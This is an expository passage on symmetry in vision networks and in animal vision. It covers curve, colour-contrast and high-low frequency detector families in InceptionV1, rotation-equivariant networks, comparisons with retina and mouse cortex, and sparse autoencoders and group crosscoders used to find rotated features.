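Only two of the eight filters are unoriented, and both pass their channel on mostly unchanged. The one that Babaiee and colleagues liken to a difference of Gaussians has a very faint surround, with published weights of 0.98 at the centre and between 0 and −0.07 elsewhere. A filter that copied the central pixel would, after the same normalisation, have weights of 0.99 at the centre and −0.02 elsewhere. The cosine similarity between these two filters is about 0.99. The other unoriented filter blurs slightly, with weights of 0.92 at the centre and about 0.16 at the four nearest neighbours.

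The argument about lost orientations is also weaker for ConvNeXt, because a shortcut adds each block's input to its output. A channel with an oriented filter can therefore keep the information that the filter removes, which may be why the other six filters can be oriented.

### The comparison with retina and cortex

The bottleneck networks reproduce the order found in mammals, with centre-surround fields before oriented ones. In the depthwise networks, the centre-surround filters come after a first layer of ordinary convolution with Gabor-like filters. Babaiee and colleagues left that first layer out of their analysis.

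The model's bottleneck is also much milder than the retina's. A single channel at full resolution has 1,024 values for a 32×32 image, one per pixel, so it is narrow only relative to the layers around it. The human retina has roughly 100 million light-sensitive cells and sends its output through about a million nerve fibres.

Real retinas also have far more variety, with 20 to 30 ganglion cell types according to Lindsey and colleagues, against one to four channels in their narrow networks. Ocko, Lindsey and colleagues, in *The emergence of multiple retinal cell types through efficient coding*, stress that each type covers the whole visual field, and they study this diversity using natural movies. Models trained on still images cannot reproduce responses to motion. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (2019) describes one such response, motion anticipation, in which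 the retina shifts its response to a moving bar forward to compensate for transmission delays.

Other theories derive centre-surround fields from a limit on the number of synapses, or from noise combined with a penalty on firing. The bottleneck account has the advantage of explaining both the retina and the cortex with one constraint and one task. But both this experiment and the one by Bertoni and colleagues used small greyscale photographs from the same collection, so neither shows whether a bottleneck would have the same effect with larger or coloured images.

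## Colour and texture boundaries: from oriented units to orientation-invariant ones

The single-channel networks of Lindsey and colleagues learn a roughly isotropic filter, whose response depends little on orientation. InceptionV1 also has orientation-invariant units, but many of them combine oriented units, and some oriented units are built from unoriented ones. Olah and colleagues traced both kinds of circuit through the weights between layers. The clearest examples involve boundaries between textures or colours.

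### High-low frequency detectors

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond to fine detail (high spatial frequency) on one side of their window and coarse or blurred detail (low frequency) on the other. The photographs that activate them most strongly often show a sharp object, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head, against a blurred background. Watermark text also activates them, so they don't need an object's edge.

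The strongest inputs to these detectors come from two groups of units in conv2d2, and all fifteen detectors use the same two groups. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of orientation. If H(x) and L(x) are the two groups' responses at position x, a detector's response before the ReLU is roughly

r = Σ s(x) (H(x) − L(x)),

where the pattern s is positive on one side of the window and negative on the other. Rotating s gives the next detector in the family.

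With two positions and s = (1, −1), this is the small edge filter from the background section, applied to texture instead of brightness. If the texture is fine on the left and coarse on the right, H − L is (1, −1) and r is 2. Swapping the sides gives −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, and a uniform fine texture gives 1 − 1 = 0. The detectors therefore have a polarity that depends on which side has the fine texture, and a half-turn reverses it.

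Schubert and colleagues checked the two groups by factorising the weights. They approximated each detector's weights as the sum of two terms, each a fixed mix of input channels multiplied by a spatial pattern. They required the mixes to be positive but let the spatial patterns take either sign. One mix represented fine textures and the other coarse ones, and their spatial patterns were nearly negatives of each other, which is why the formula above needs only one s. The architecture may contribute to this clean result, because this branch of mixed3a first reduces its input to a small number of channels. However, the same method gave similar factors in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a 50-layer residual network, some of which, they note, lack this bottleneck.

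Schubert and colleagues next checked the detectors by adjusting images to excite each one as strongly as possible. The resulting images always had fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. They then made artificial patterns with a different frequency on each side, rotated them through a full circle and varied the ratio between the frequencies. Each detector responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the detectors covered all 360 degrees. They tested the two input mixes with single-frequency patterns and found that their responses depended on frequency and very little on orientation.

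That last test matters because the detectors could have gotten their orientation from oriented texture units in the layer below. One of their inputs, unit 181 in conv2d2, seems to compare the textures on its two sides. But its weights to one detector follow the same pattern as those of the fine-texture group, so the detector seems to use it to detect fine detail, not orientation.

In the next layer, mixed3b, the high-low frequency detectors mainly support units that respond to boundaries between objects. One such unit detects vertical boundaries and has strong positive weights on detectors of both polarities. It discards polarity in the same way as the complex Gabor units in conv2d1, but still prefers vertical boundaries. Of the 20 mixed3b units most strongly connected to the fifteen high-low frequency detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

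### Colour contrast units and the transposed pattern

A colour contrast unit responds to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Olah and colleagues show several green-purple contrast units, at different orientations, feeding two colour centre-surround units. One prefers a green centre in a purple ring, and the other prefers the reverse.

A small calculation explains how oriented units can add up to an unoriented one. Let c be the amount of green minus the amount of purple at a pixel, with c₀ at the centre and c₁ to c₄ at its four nearest neighbours. Ignoring the ReLU, a contrast unit computes the difference between two neighbouring pixels. Adding the four differences that point outwards from the centre gives

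(c₀ − c₁) + (c₀ − c₂) + (c₀ − c₃) + (c₀ − c₄) = 4c₀ − (c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + c₄).

These are the weights of the 3×3 centre-surround filter in the previous section. Each contrast unit has to be in the right place to excite the green-centre unit. One that prefers green on its left and purple on its right should excite it from the right of the centre, where a green spot would end, and inhibit it from the left.

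Olah and colleagues describe this as the transpose of the texture circuit's weight pattern. In a matrix with a row for each output and a column for each input, the weights from one unoriented texture input to the fifteen detectors form a column of rotated patterns, while the weights from the rotated contrast units to one centre-surround unit form a row.

A third circuit uses both arrangements in succession. Two mostly unoriented inputs, one for colour in general and one for black and white, feed oriented units that respond most strongly to colour on one side and black and white on the other. Those units then feed centre-surround units that respond most strongly to a black-and-white centre in a coloured ring, or the reverse. A layer with large enough filters could compare centre and ring directly, but the intermediate units may be useful because they also feed other units.

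The arrangement of the oriented inputs determines what the unoriented unit detects. A small-circle detector sums early line-like units placed around its centre, each perpendicular to the radius. Turning each input by 90 degrees, so that it points along the radius, gives a detector of diverging lines.

The evidence for the colour circuits is weaker than for the texture detectors. It consists of the units' weights and images optimised to excite them, whereas the rotation experiments that Olah and colleagues cite concern high-low frequency detectors and curve detectors. Other researchers have found related units in other networks by measuring responses. *Spatial and Colour Opponency in Anatomically Constrained Deep Networks* (2019) defines double-opponent units as those that are opponent in both colour and space. The way the input encoded colour made little difference to the distribution of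 these units. It was almost the same in networks trained on RGB images as in networks trained on images in CIELAB, a colour space that separates lightness from colour.

### Why a hue shift can equal a half-turn

Rotation and hue are separate properties of an image, but they interact in colour contrast units. An idealised unit has weights s(x)c, where s is an odd spatial pattern (positive on one side and negative on the other) and c is a set of three weights for red, green and blue.

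Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues (2023), in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks*, describe a hue shift as a rotation of colour space about the grey axis, the line on which red, green and blue are equal. A shift of 180 degrees multiplies each colour by the matrix

| | Red in | Green in | Blue in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red out | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Green out | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| Blue out | 2/3 | 2/3 | −1/3 |

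This leaves grey, (1, 1, 1), unchanged and turns the green-versus-purple weights (−1, 2, −1) into (1, −2, 1), their negative. A half-turn in space negates s instead. Both operations turn s(x)c into −s(x)c, so

(hue + 180°, orientation) = (hue, orientation + 180°).

Eight directions and six hues give 48 possible labels but only 24 different units. Olah and colleagues therefore chart the family by varying orientation over 360 degrees but hue over only 180.

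A half-turn is equivalent to a hue shift only if the spatial pattern is odd and the unit is insensitive to brightness. A centre-surround pattern is even, so a half-turn does not change it, while a hue shift turns a green centre purple. InceptionV1 therefore needs two separate centre-surround units for one pair of hues. The equivalence also fails for a contrast unit that prefers light green on the left and dark purple on the right, because a hue shift swaps only the colours, while a half-turn also moves the lighter side to the right.

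The hues that units prefer may also be unevenly spread. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) finds that units in trained networks prefer green and magenta. These two hues are opposites, so a shift of 180 degrees only swaps them. A smaller shift turns a common preference into a rarer one, so the network may have no unit that matches the shifted version.

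### How many oriented units an invariant one needs

The texture formula also gives an idea of how each detector's response changes as a boundary rotates. Suppose s is a ramp that rises steadily across the window, so that s(x) = x · u, where u is a vector of length one pointing in the detector's direction. Then

r = u · Σ x (H(x) − L(x)).

The sum is a vector that depends only on the image, and r is its projection onto u. As the boundary rotates, r follows a cosine, and the ReLU sets the negative half to zero. A detector with direction θₖ therefore responds to a boundary at angle θ with max(0, cos(θ − θₖ)), which is half-rectified cosine tuning.

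Summing the responses of four detectors at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives |cos θ| + |sin θ|, the same sum as for a complex Gabor unit with four phases. The sum's highest value is 41% above its lowest. With eight detectors, the sum ranges from 2.41 to 2.61, a variation of 8%.

| Evenly spaced directions | Highest sum above lowest |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 41% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 8 | 8% |
| 16 | 2% |

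Five directions work better than eight because they cover more distinct axes. Two opposite detectors share an axis, and their responses add up to |cos(θ − θₖ)|, so eight directions cover only four axes, while five directions cover five.

Real families with narrower tuning need more units than this, since halving the width of every tuning curve doubles the number needed for the same evenness. Removing one of the eight detectors lowers the sum to 1.41 in the missing direction and leaves it at up to 2.61 on the opposite side, a variation of 85%, unless larger weights on the neighbouring units compensate. Rotating a single straight boundary would reveal this gap, but rotating a complete circle would not, because the circle looks the same at every angle.

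It is not obvious why the network learns fifteen detectors if four with ramp-shaped weights already hold all the information about direction. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Olah and Batson explore this question with a toy model. Their network had to compress and then reconstruct many features arranged around a circle, where each feature's activity was a half-rectified cosine with an adjustable width. They describe an "emergent discretization", in which the network represents the circle with discrete units instead of two continuous coordinates. They call these results extremely preliminary, and suspect that training failure explains the discretization at the narrowest width.

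One possible advantage of many narrowly tuned units is that they can distinguish two crossing edges from a single edge. If two numbers instead encode an edge as (cos θ, sin θ), edges at 0 and 90 degrees in the same place add up to (1, 1), which is also the code for one stronger edge at 45 degrees.

### One rule for the weights

All of these circuits approximately follow one rule. If W(a → b) is the weight from unit a to unit b, and T is a transformation that turns each unit into its transformed copy, then

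W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b)).

When T is a shift, this rule is the weight sharing of ordinary convolution. When T is a rotation, it rotates both a unit's preferred orientation and its position. If the input is unoriented, it has no orientation to rotate, so the rule reduces to the rotating weight patterns of the texture circuit. If the output is unoriented, the rule gives the transposed pattern.

If both layers have rotated copies, the weights between two units depend only on the angle between them. Ten copies in each layer give 100 connections between pairs of units, but only ten different weight patterns to explain. Hue works the same way. In Olah and colleagues' example, a colour centre-surround unit receives excitation from the unit with the same hue in the previous layer and inhibition from units with slightly different hues. The circuit for line detectors combines both kinds of symmetry.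 These units receive excitation from colour contrasts across the line and inhibition from contrasts at right angles to these. The weights rotate with the line and are the same for all hues.

The rule holds only loosely in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues note that some families are missing rotated copies, and that a unit's connections may differ slightly from those of its relatives. They also chose examples that are easy to interpret, such as hue units with simple weights, while other units respond to a range of hues and have more complicated connections. They estimate that the vast majority of features in early vision belong to families related by rotation, hue, scale or a combination of these. This estimate comes from sorting units by hand, so it doesn't measure how closely the weights follow the rule.

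### Networks that impose the rule

Bergstra, Courville and Bengio (2011), in *The Statistical Inefficiency of Sparse Coding for Images*, took the idea to an extreme with a single learned filter. Sparse coding represents an image as a weighted sum of a few elements from a dictionary. Their dictionary consisted of 500 to 4,000 copies of one filter at random positions, angles and scales. Training adjusted only the filter's shape, and it became a Gabor filter. At many settings, the model needed only half as many coefficients as an ordinary dictionary of the same size to reconstruct new images equally well. Both kinds of dictionary were trained on just 5,000 small photographs, too few for the ordinary ones, the larger of which partly memorised the training images. The experiment therefore mainly shows how much less training data a dictionary needs when its elements share one filter.

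Cohen and Welling brought weight sharing to the hidden layers of deep networks with the group convolution, which applies each filter at every position and at every rotation in a chosen set, usually four quarter turns. With four rotations, each filter produces four maps. In later layers, a filter has weights on all four maps of each input, and rotating the filter turns these weights in space and moves them from one map to the next. The rule then holds exactly. Adding mirror images gives eight versions of each filter, one for each element of the dihedral group of the square.

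They tested the method on randomly rotated handwritten digits, using networks with about the same number of weights:

| Network | Error (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary convolution | 5.03 |
| Four rotations, keeping only the largest response after every layer | 3.21 |
| Four rotations, keeping only the largest response after the last convolution | 2.28 |

Discarding orientation in every layer was better than having no rotated copies but worse than keeping orientation until the end. This fits InceptionV1, where some units discard orientation early and others pass it on.

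Classification of photographs also improved, although most objects in them are upright. Building rotations and reflections into a 44-layer residual network reduced its error on CIFAR-10 from 9.45% to 6.46%. When the training images included random flips and small shifts, the gain was much smaller, from 5.61% to 4.94%, so ordinary data augmentation can provide part of the benefit.

Lengyel and colleagues applied the same construction to hue, citing the hue families in InceptionV1 as motivation. In one test, networks had to recognise a digit and its colour (red, green or blue) when some combinations were rare in training. The network with three hue-shifted copies of each filter reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 71.6% for an ordinary network of similar size. Networks that discarded hue could only guess the colour, which would limit them to about 33% even if they recognised every digit, and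 they scored below 30%.

Olah and colleagues built a model to see which features would appear under an imposed symmetry. The model roughly follows InceptionV1, but half of its units come in 16 rotated copies and the other half are constrained to be invariant to rotation. In mixed3b, it learned counterparts of several large InceptionV1 families, including detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. The researchers regard this as a successful prediction. The evidence is that the model learned rotated copies of much the same features, since the architecture forces the copying itself. However, the researchers judged the resemblance by eye.

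The model's accuracy on ImageNet was "abysmal", which the researchers attribute to a lack of tuning. Later results also suggest that the imposed rotations are not to blame. *REViT* (2026) builds quarter turns and reflections into a vision transformer, a network that relies on attention instead of convolution alone. It reaches 79.3% on ImageNet, compared with 72.1% for an ordinary vision transformer of similar size trained on rotated and flipped images. *Quick ViTs* (2025) reports that a large transformer with the same eight symmetries matched the original on later tasks with 61% of the computation. Both use eight transformations that fit the pixel grid exactly, whereas most of the 16 rotations in the earlier model require interpolation between pixels.

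### High and low frequencies in mouse visual cortex

High-low frequency detectors surprised the researchers who found them. Schubert and colleagues found similar units in three networks with quite different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a 50-layer residual network), always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. All of these networks learned from photographs, which may be why they share these units. If so, animals could have similar cells.

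Five years later, Ding, Tran and colleagues reported a close parallel in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* (2026). They recorded from mice viewing 5,100 photographs and trained convolutional networks to predict each neuron's response. For each neuron, they generated 20 images that were as different as possible but should each produce at least 85% of the neuron's maximum response. When shown to the mice, these images produced 75% of the maximum on average.

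For many neurons, the images showed that one part of the receptive field preferred a fixed pattern, while the other responded to almost any crop from a particular texture. The texture part preferred higher frequencies than the fixed part in 77% of neurons. Blanking the fixed part of a neuron's preferred image reduced the response to 74%, and blanking the texture part reduced it to 33%.

Ding and colleagues then filled the outlines of birds with one grating and the backgrounds with another, and searched for the crop that most strongly activated each neuron's model. For 99% of the neurons, this crop contained a boundary. The two sides differed only in frequency for 39% of the neurons, only in orientation for 22% and in both for 38%. Most simulated simple and complex cells responded most strongly to a single grating instead. Ding and colleagues tested these crops only on the models, unlike the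 20 images per neuron. The models are themselves convolutional networks.

The paper explicitly compares the mouse neurons to high-low frequency detectors, but the match is partial. The detectors in InceptionV1 respond to coarse texture in general, while the low-frequency part of a mouse neuron's receptive field usually requires one specific pattern. The study also does not show that the neurons form a rotated family built from two shared inputs, which is the part of the InceptionV1 finding that concerns symmetry.

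Some evidence from mouse visual cortex suggests that cells become more invariant by combining less invariant ones. Using a data set that maps both the responses and the wiring of one mouse's visual cortex, Ding and colleagues compared 706 connected pairs of neurons with pairs whose fibres ran close together without connecting. On a scale where an ideal simple cell scores 0 and an ideal complex cell scores 1, the receiving neuron scored 0.16 higher than the sending one in connected pairs and 0.14 higher in the others. The difference between these two gaps is statistically significant but small, and the connected pairs came from only 19 sending neurons.

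## Curve detectors: one unit per orientation

Mixed3b, the layer after the high-low frequency detectors, contains ten units that respond to curved lines and boundaries, each at a different orientation. They are the best-studied rotated family in InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues find these curve detectors a useful test case because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept, and detectors of ears or faces, which many doubt. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and mixed3b is close enough to the image that researchers can trace the connections back to the pixels. The team that mapped the network's early layers spent months on these units, though it had expected to need only a week.

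### How the ten units respond to a rotating curve

The units respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, in images 224 pixels wide, but they tolerate a wide range of radii. They prefer a different colour on each side of the curve. They also respond slightly more when short lines cross the curve at right angles, though nobody has established why. A curve's orientation here is the direction in which it bulges, so it ranges over 360 degrees, whereas a straight line's orientation ranges over only 180.

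Each unit fires at only about 10% of image positions. Unit 379, the one studied most closely, has an average value of about −200 before the ReLU and is positive in 11% of cases. Larger positive values are exponentially rarer. Values near zero tend to come from straight lines and images without arcs, and sometimes from curves about 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation. Curves further away give the most negative values.

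To check that the units detect the same feature at different orientations, the team took photographs that excite one unit, rotated them, and recorded the response of every unit in the family. Each unit's response is bell-shaped around its preferred orientation, and as one unit's response falls, the next unit's rises.

An idealised family shows how this works. Suppose that a unit responds with cos 2d when the curve is d degrees from its preferred orientation, and with zero when d is above 45. Ten evenly spaced units are 36 degrees apart, and their responses are as follows:

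| Orientation of the curve | 0° | 9° | 18° | 27° | 36° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit that prefers 0° | 1 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| Unit that prefers 36° | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Sum of all ten units | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.62 | 1.54 | 1.62 |

The sum of the ten units' responses varies by only 5%, while the relative responses of neighbouring units give the curve's orientation. Rotating the curve by 36 degrees moves the whole pattern of responses one unit along. This is the equivariance f(gx) = g f(x), where the g on the right reorders the ten units. Olah and colleagues say that the real family of curve detectors satisfies this definition at least approximately.

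The real units are unevenly spaced, with two large gaps and some smaller ones in the range of orientations. In the idealised family, removing one unit would cut the summed response at its preferred orientation from 1.62 to 0.62. The real responses are also less smooth than those in the model. Tiny changes in the orientation or radius of a drawn curve can change a unit's response by several standard deviations.

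Curve detectors also exist in the neighbouring layers, where they are less clean. In conv2d2 and mixed3a, they also respond weakly to the opposite orientation, 180 degrees away. The team calls these extra responses echoes, and they are gone in mixed3b. In mixed4a, units that look like curve detectors often respond to particular objects, such as the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Ruling out other explanations

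A unit that fires for curves might instead be detecting something that often accompanies them. For example, many of the photographs that excite unit 379 most strongly show clocks. Adjusting an image until it excites the unit as strongly as possible can help separate the two possibilities, because everything in the resulting image is there because it increased the response. For these units, the result is always a curve, even when the optimization is set up to favor varied images.

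That method shows only what causes the strongest responses. To examine the weaker ones, one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves more than 45 degrees from the unit's preferred orientation, and unrelated images. The researcher couldn't see how strongly unit 379 had responded to each image. The strongest responses came from curves, but many weak ones came from images labelled unrelated. Because weak responses are much more common, the unit usually fires without a clear curve. When responses are weighted by size, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output.

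The team attributes much of the rest to labelling errors. A unit's value before the ReLU is a weighted sum, so multiplying each input by its weight gives that input's contribution. Images generated from these contributions often revealed faint curves that the researcher had missed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the unit's main inputs themselves detect lines and small curves, so an image of their contributions is likely to contain curve-like pieces whatever was in the photograph.

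Drawn curves are a cleaner test, and the best ones excited the units by up to 24 standard deviations above their average response to photographs. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The units also responded partly to straight edges within a narrow range of orientations, so they might have been detecting any shape with a suitable edge. To check, the team drew angles made of two straight lines. A unit responded when either line matched the direction of its preferred curve, and most strongly when the whole angle resembled that curve. Rounding the corner increased the response further, so the units respond to curvature as well as to edge direction.

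The weights give independent evidence. Olah and colleagues examined the 5×5 grids of weights connecting the early curve detectors of mixed3a to the curve detectors of mixed3b. The weights from an early detector of the same orientation are positive along the path of the curve, so the later unit is excited by a matching piece of curve at each point. Early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path, which would help remove the echoes. The pattern rotates from one unit to the next. These grids combine two successive layers of weights and ignore the ReLU between them. There are also many smaller weights whose purpose Olah and colleagues do not understand.

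Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested this reading of the weights by building a network by hand. Its curve units respond to drawn curves much as the trained ones do, over a range of radii and orientations, so the algorithm is sufficient to detect drawn curves. However, the handmade units perform poorly under changes in colour and texture that have little effect on the trained ones. The design therefore leaves out something that matters in photographs.

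Olah and colleagues accept that curve detectors may have a rare second cause of firing that these tests missed. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a 50-layer residual network.

### From curves to circles

A circle contains an arc of every orientation, each in a different place. The top of a circle bulges upwards, so a circle detector needs positive weights from the upward-bulging curve unit at positions above its centre, from the downward-bulging unit at positions below it, and from the units for other orientations at the corresponding positions around it. Olah and colleagues found this rotating weight pattern, the same one as in the colour circuits, in the connections from curve detectors to circle detectors.

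The resulting unit is invariant to rotation because, when the image turns about the unit's centre, an arc moves to a new position and excites a different curve unit, whose weights to the resulting unit are positive at that position. A unit that summed the curve units without regard to position would also be invariant, but it would respond to any curve anywhere in the window. Olah and colleagues also describe evolute detectors, which combine the same curve units in a different arrangement and respond to curves that face away from the centre.

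The circuit recurs at three scales. Curve detectors in conv2d2 feed a small circle detector in mixed3a, those in mixed3a feed a medium-sized evolute detector in mixed3b, and those in mixed3b feed large circle and evolute detectors in mixed4a. The layers do not share weights, so the network learned similar wiring separately at each scale.

The gaps in the curve family should make this invariance imperfect. One could test this by moving a short arc around the circle and recording where the detector's response drops.

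### Curve features without a unit of their own

Mixed3b also has "double curve" units, which the count of ten curve detectors leaves out. Each responds to curves at two very different orientations, and together they cover some of the orientations that the ten detectors miss. Olah and colleagues describe something similar deeper in the network, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over units that mostly detect dogs. They call this superposition, and suggest that it lets a layer represent more features than it has units if the features rarely occur together.

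If a layer stores features in combinations of units, examining the units one by one will miss some features. A sparse autoencoder searches for the combinations. It approximates the vector x of a layer's responses at one position as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of activity across the units, and fᵢ(x) is the strength of that feature in this input. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total of the strengths, so that only a few features are active at once.

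Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on the activity of each of the five early layers. Gorton sampled this activity at ten positions in each of the photographs used to train InceptionV1, favoring positions with strong responses. Each autoencoder processed 5 billion activity vectors during training. For mixed3b, Gorton used only the branch with 5×5 filters, where the curve detectors are concentrated. The dictionary for that branch had 768 features, eight times the branch's 96 units.

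Gorton then tested the features on the same kind of drawn curves the team used for the units. Some features closely matched the known curve detectors. Others responded to curves in several of the gaps, at orientations that no single curve unit covered. Gorton gives tuning plots for a selection of the new features but does not count them, so their number can't be compared with the original ten.

The three autoencoder features with the largest weights on double curve unit 359 were a detector for each of its two curves and another double curve feature. Gorton suspected that the double curve feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. As the penalty increased, the double curve feature's strongest response fell, while those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but a stronger penalty can itself favour more specialised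 features.

Some examples from other layers concern polarity as well as rotation. Olah and colleagues could not classify unit 44 of conv2d1. The autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients at various orientations, features for colour contrast, and complex Gabor filters. Counting the complex Gabor units in that layer would therefore miss some features that ignore polarity. In mixed3b, a unit for boundaries with fur on one side split into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both at the same orientation.

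Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents the cases as examples, not as a systematic survey. Gorton had assumed that each feature would stay within one branch of the layer, but many features in an autoencoder trained on all the branches of mixed3b were spread across branches. Even the feature most specific to the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weights there. Curve detectors were among the most concentrated features, so the problem affects them less than most, but some curve features may remain hidden in combinations that cross branches.

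### The group crosscoder

An ordinary sparse autoencoder does not identify which of its curve features are rotated copies of each other, so someone has to notice the resemblance and test it with drawn curves. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) builds this comparison into the training. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs several activity vectors at once, originally from different layers or networks. A group crosscoder instead reconstructs a layer's responses to transformed versions of the same image. The transformations form a group in the mathematical sense, which means they can be combined and undone.

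Gorton used 16 rotations, in steps of 22.5 degrees, together with 16 reflections. They form the dihedral group of a regular 16-sided polygon. The procedure has five steps:

1. Make the 32 transformed versions of a photograph and run each through InceptionV1 as far as mixed3b.
2. Choose ten positions in the untransformed response map, favouring those with strong responses. All of them lie within a central circle, because rotation disturbs the edges of the image.
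3. Undo each transformation on its response map, so that a chosen position refers to the same part of the photograph in all 32 maps.
4. For each position, join the 32 activity vectors into one long vector x. With all 480 units of mixed3b, x has 15,360 entries.
5. Train the crosscoder to reconstruct x from x₀ alone, the activity vector for the untransformed photograph.

The encoder and decoder are

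f = max(0, Wₑx₀ + bₑ) and x̂ = W_d f + b_d,

where f lists the strengths of the features and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training minimises the average over the data of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖,

where dᵢ is the column of W_d for feature i. The first term is the squared error over all 32 versions. The second is the sparsity penalty. It multiplies each feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector, so that the crosscoder can't avoid the penalty by making the strengths small and the vectors long. Gorton set λ to 3×10⁻⁷ and passed through the data once.

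The encoder receives only x₀, so each feature has to predict how the layer would respond if the photograph were rotated or flipped. The feature's decoder vector dᵢ has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. For example, in a feature for upward-bulging curves, the block for a half-turn should contain the layer's response to a downward-bulging curve.

A smaller case with four quarter turns and four curve units shows how to recognise rotated copies. Each unit is named for the direction in which its curve bulges. As the image turns anticlockwise, the active units in successive blocks of a feature for upward curves are up, left, down and right. For a feature for leftward curves, they are left, down, right and up. The two lists differ at every position, so the cosine between the two vectors is 0. Moving the upward feature's first block to the end makes the lists identical, and the cosine becomes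 1.

Gorton's similarity score therefore tries every transformation and keeps the best result:

S(i, j) = max over g of cos(dᵢ, g dⱼ).

Applying a rotation g to a decoder vector shifts the order of its blocks without changing their contents. A reflection swaps the rotation blocks with the reflection blocks and reverses their order. Ten curve units cannot map exactly onto one another in steps of 22.5 degrees, but the method doesn't require evenly spaced units because the crosscoder compares patterns of activity across the whole layer.

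The same blocks reveal a single feature's own symmetry. Gorton calculated the cosine between every pair of blocks within one feature and displayed the results as a grid. If the shape that the feature detects looks the same after a certain rotation, the blocks that far apart should match. Geometry predicts the following:

| Shape | Smallest rotation that leaves it unchanged | Mirror image is a rotated copy? |
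|---|---|---|
| Arc | 360° | yes |
| Straight line | 180° | yes |
| S-curve | 180° | no |
| Square hatching | 90° | yes |
| Circle | any | yes |

Gorton shows grids for three features of decreasing curvature. Curve features match themselves only after a full turn. The grid for feature 295, a line detector, has two extra stripes, which show that it also matches itself after 180 degrees. This agrees with Olah and colleagues, who describe some families as repeating after 180 degrees and hatch-texture detectors as repeating after 90 degrees.

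Rotating an edge by 180 degrees reverses its polarity, so a feature that matches itself after that rotation must either ignore polarity or detect a line that looks the same on both sides.

The grids may look more regular than the network is, because training on squared error pushes the decoder towards the average response to a rotated photograph, given the features active in the original. Averaging partly cancels irregularities that vary between photographs, such as the sensitivity to tiny changes in orientation.

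Gorton also used the similarity scores to draw a map of all the features, with similar ones close together. The features formed separate clusters that largely matched the families people had sorted by hand. Within a cluster of corners and "divots" (sharp curves that stick out), the features ran from angular to rounded. A similar map for an ordinary sparse autoencoder had some structure within families, but the boundaries between families were much less distinct.

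This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder. The map of crosscoder features used the score that ignores orientation, while the map of ordinary features used the plain cosine, which can place two rotated copies of one curve detector far apart. Gorton describes an earlier method that would allow a fairer comparison. It records how strongly an ordinary autoencoder's features respond to each transformed image, then reorders those responses in the same way. The paper doesn't report results for this method. It also gives no numerical score for how well the clusters match the known families, and it covers one layer of one network.

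### The number of features depends on the dictionary

Sparse autoencoders may find curve features that the units miss, but the number they find could depend on the autoencoder as much as on the network. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders of different sizes on points spread around a circle, a simple stand-in for orientation. A circle needs only two coordinates, but the autoencoders divided it into more and more short arcs as the number of features grew. The loss kept falling until there were dozens of features.

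The penalty explains why. Suppose N features point in evenly spaced directions around the circle. Exact reconstruction of a point that lies on a feature's direction takes a total strength of 1. A point midway between two neighbouring features needs both features, with strengths that add up to 1/cos(180°/N). This total is 41% higher than 1 for four features, 8% higher for eight and 1% higher for 24. Each new feature therefore reduces the penalty a little, even though the circle is no more complicated.

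Real curves also vary in strength, since a faint curve produces weaker responses than a sharp one. When Michaud and colleagues let the points vary in distance from the centre as well as angle, the autoencoders soon stopped dividing the circle further. Michaud and colleagues leave open to what extent autoencoders trained on real networks do the same.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem for other shapes in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* A manifold is a smooth curve or surface, such as the loop that a layer's activity follows as a curve in the image rotates. An autoencoder can capture a manifold with a small group of features that are all active at every point, or tile it with features that each cover one part. In tests on mixtures of known shapes, compact capture worked best when about four features were active at once. When fewer were active, unrelated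 groups of features shared each shape, and when more were active, many redundant features responded to every point. In real language models, Bhalla and colleagues mostly found an untidy mixture of capture and tiling.

The features Gorton found at the missing orientations are good evidence that mixed3b represents curves there. But the number of features in each gap is not evidence of how many curve detectors the network has, because a larger dictionary or a stronger penalty could give a different number. The same objection partly applies to the original count of ten units, which included only those clean enough for people to recognise.

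### One block for all orientations

A dictionary can avoid the problem by treating the whole loop as one feature. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) replaces single directions with blocks of several directions that switch on and off together. If z is the vector of a block's coefficients, its length ‖z‖ measures how strongly the feature is present, and its position within the block gives the feature's form. For curves, the length should indicate that a curve is present, and the position should give its orientation. A block resembles a complex wavelet in the learned scattering network, but it keeps the angle that the modulus discards.

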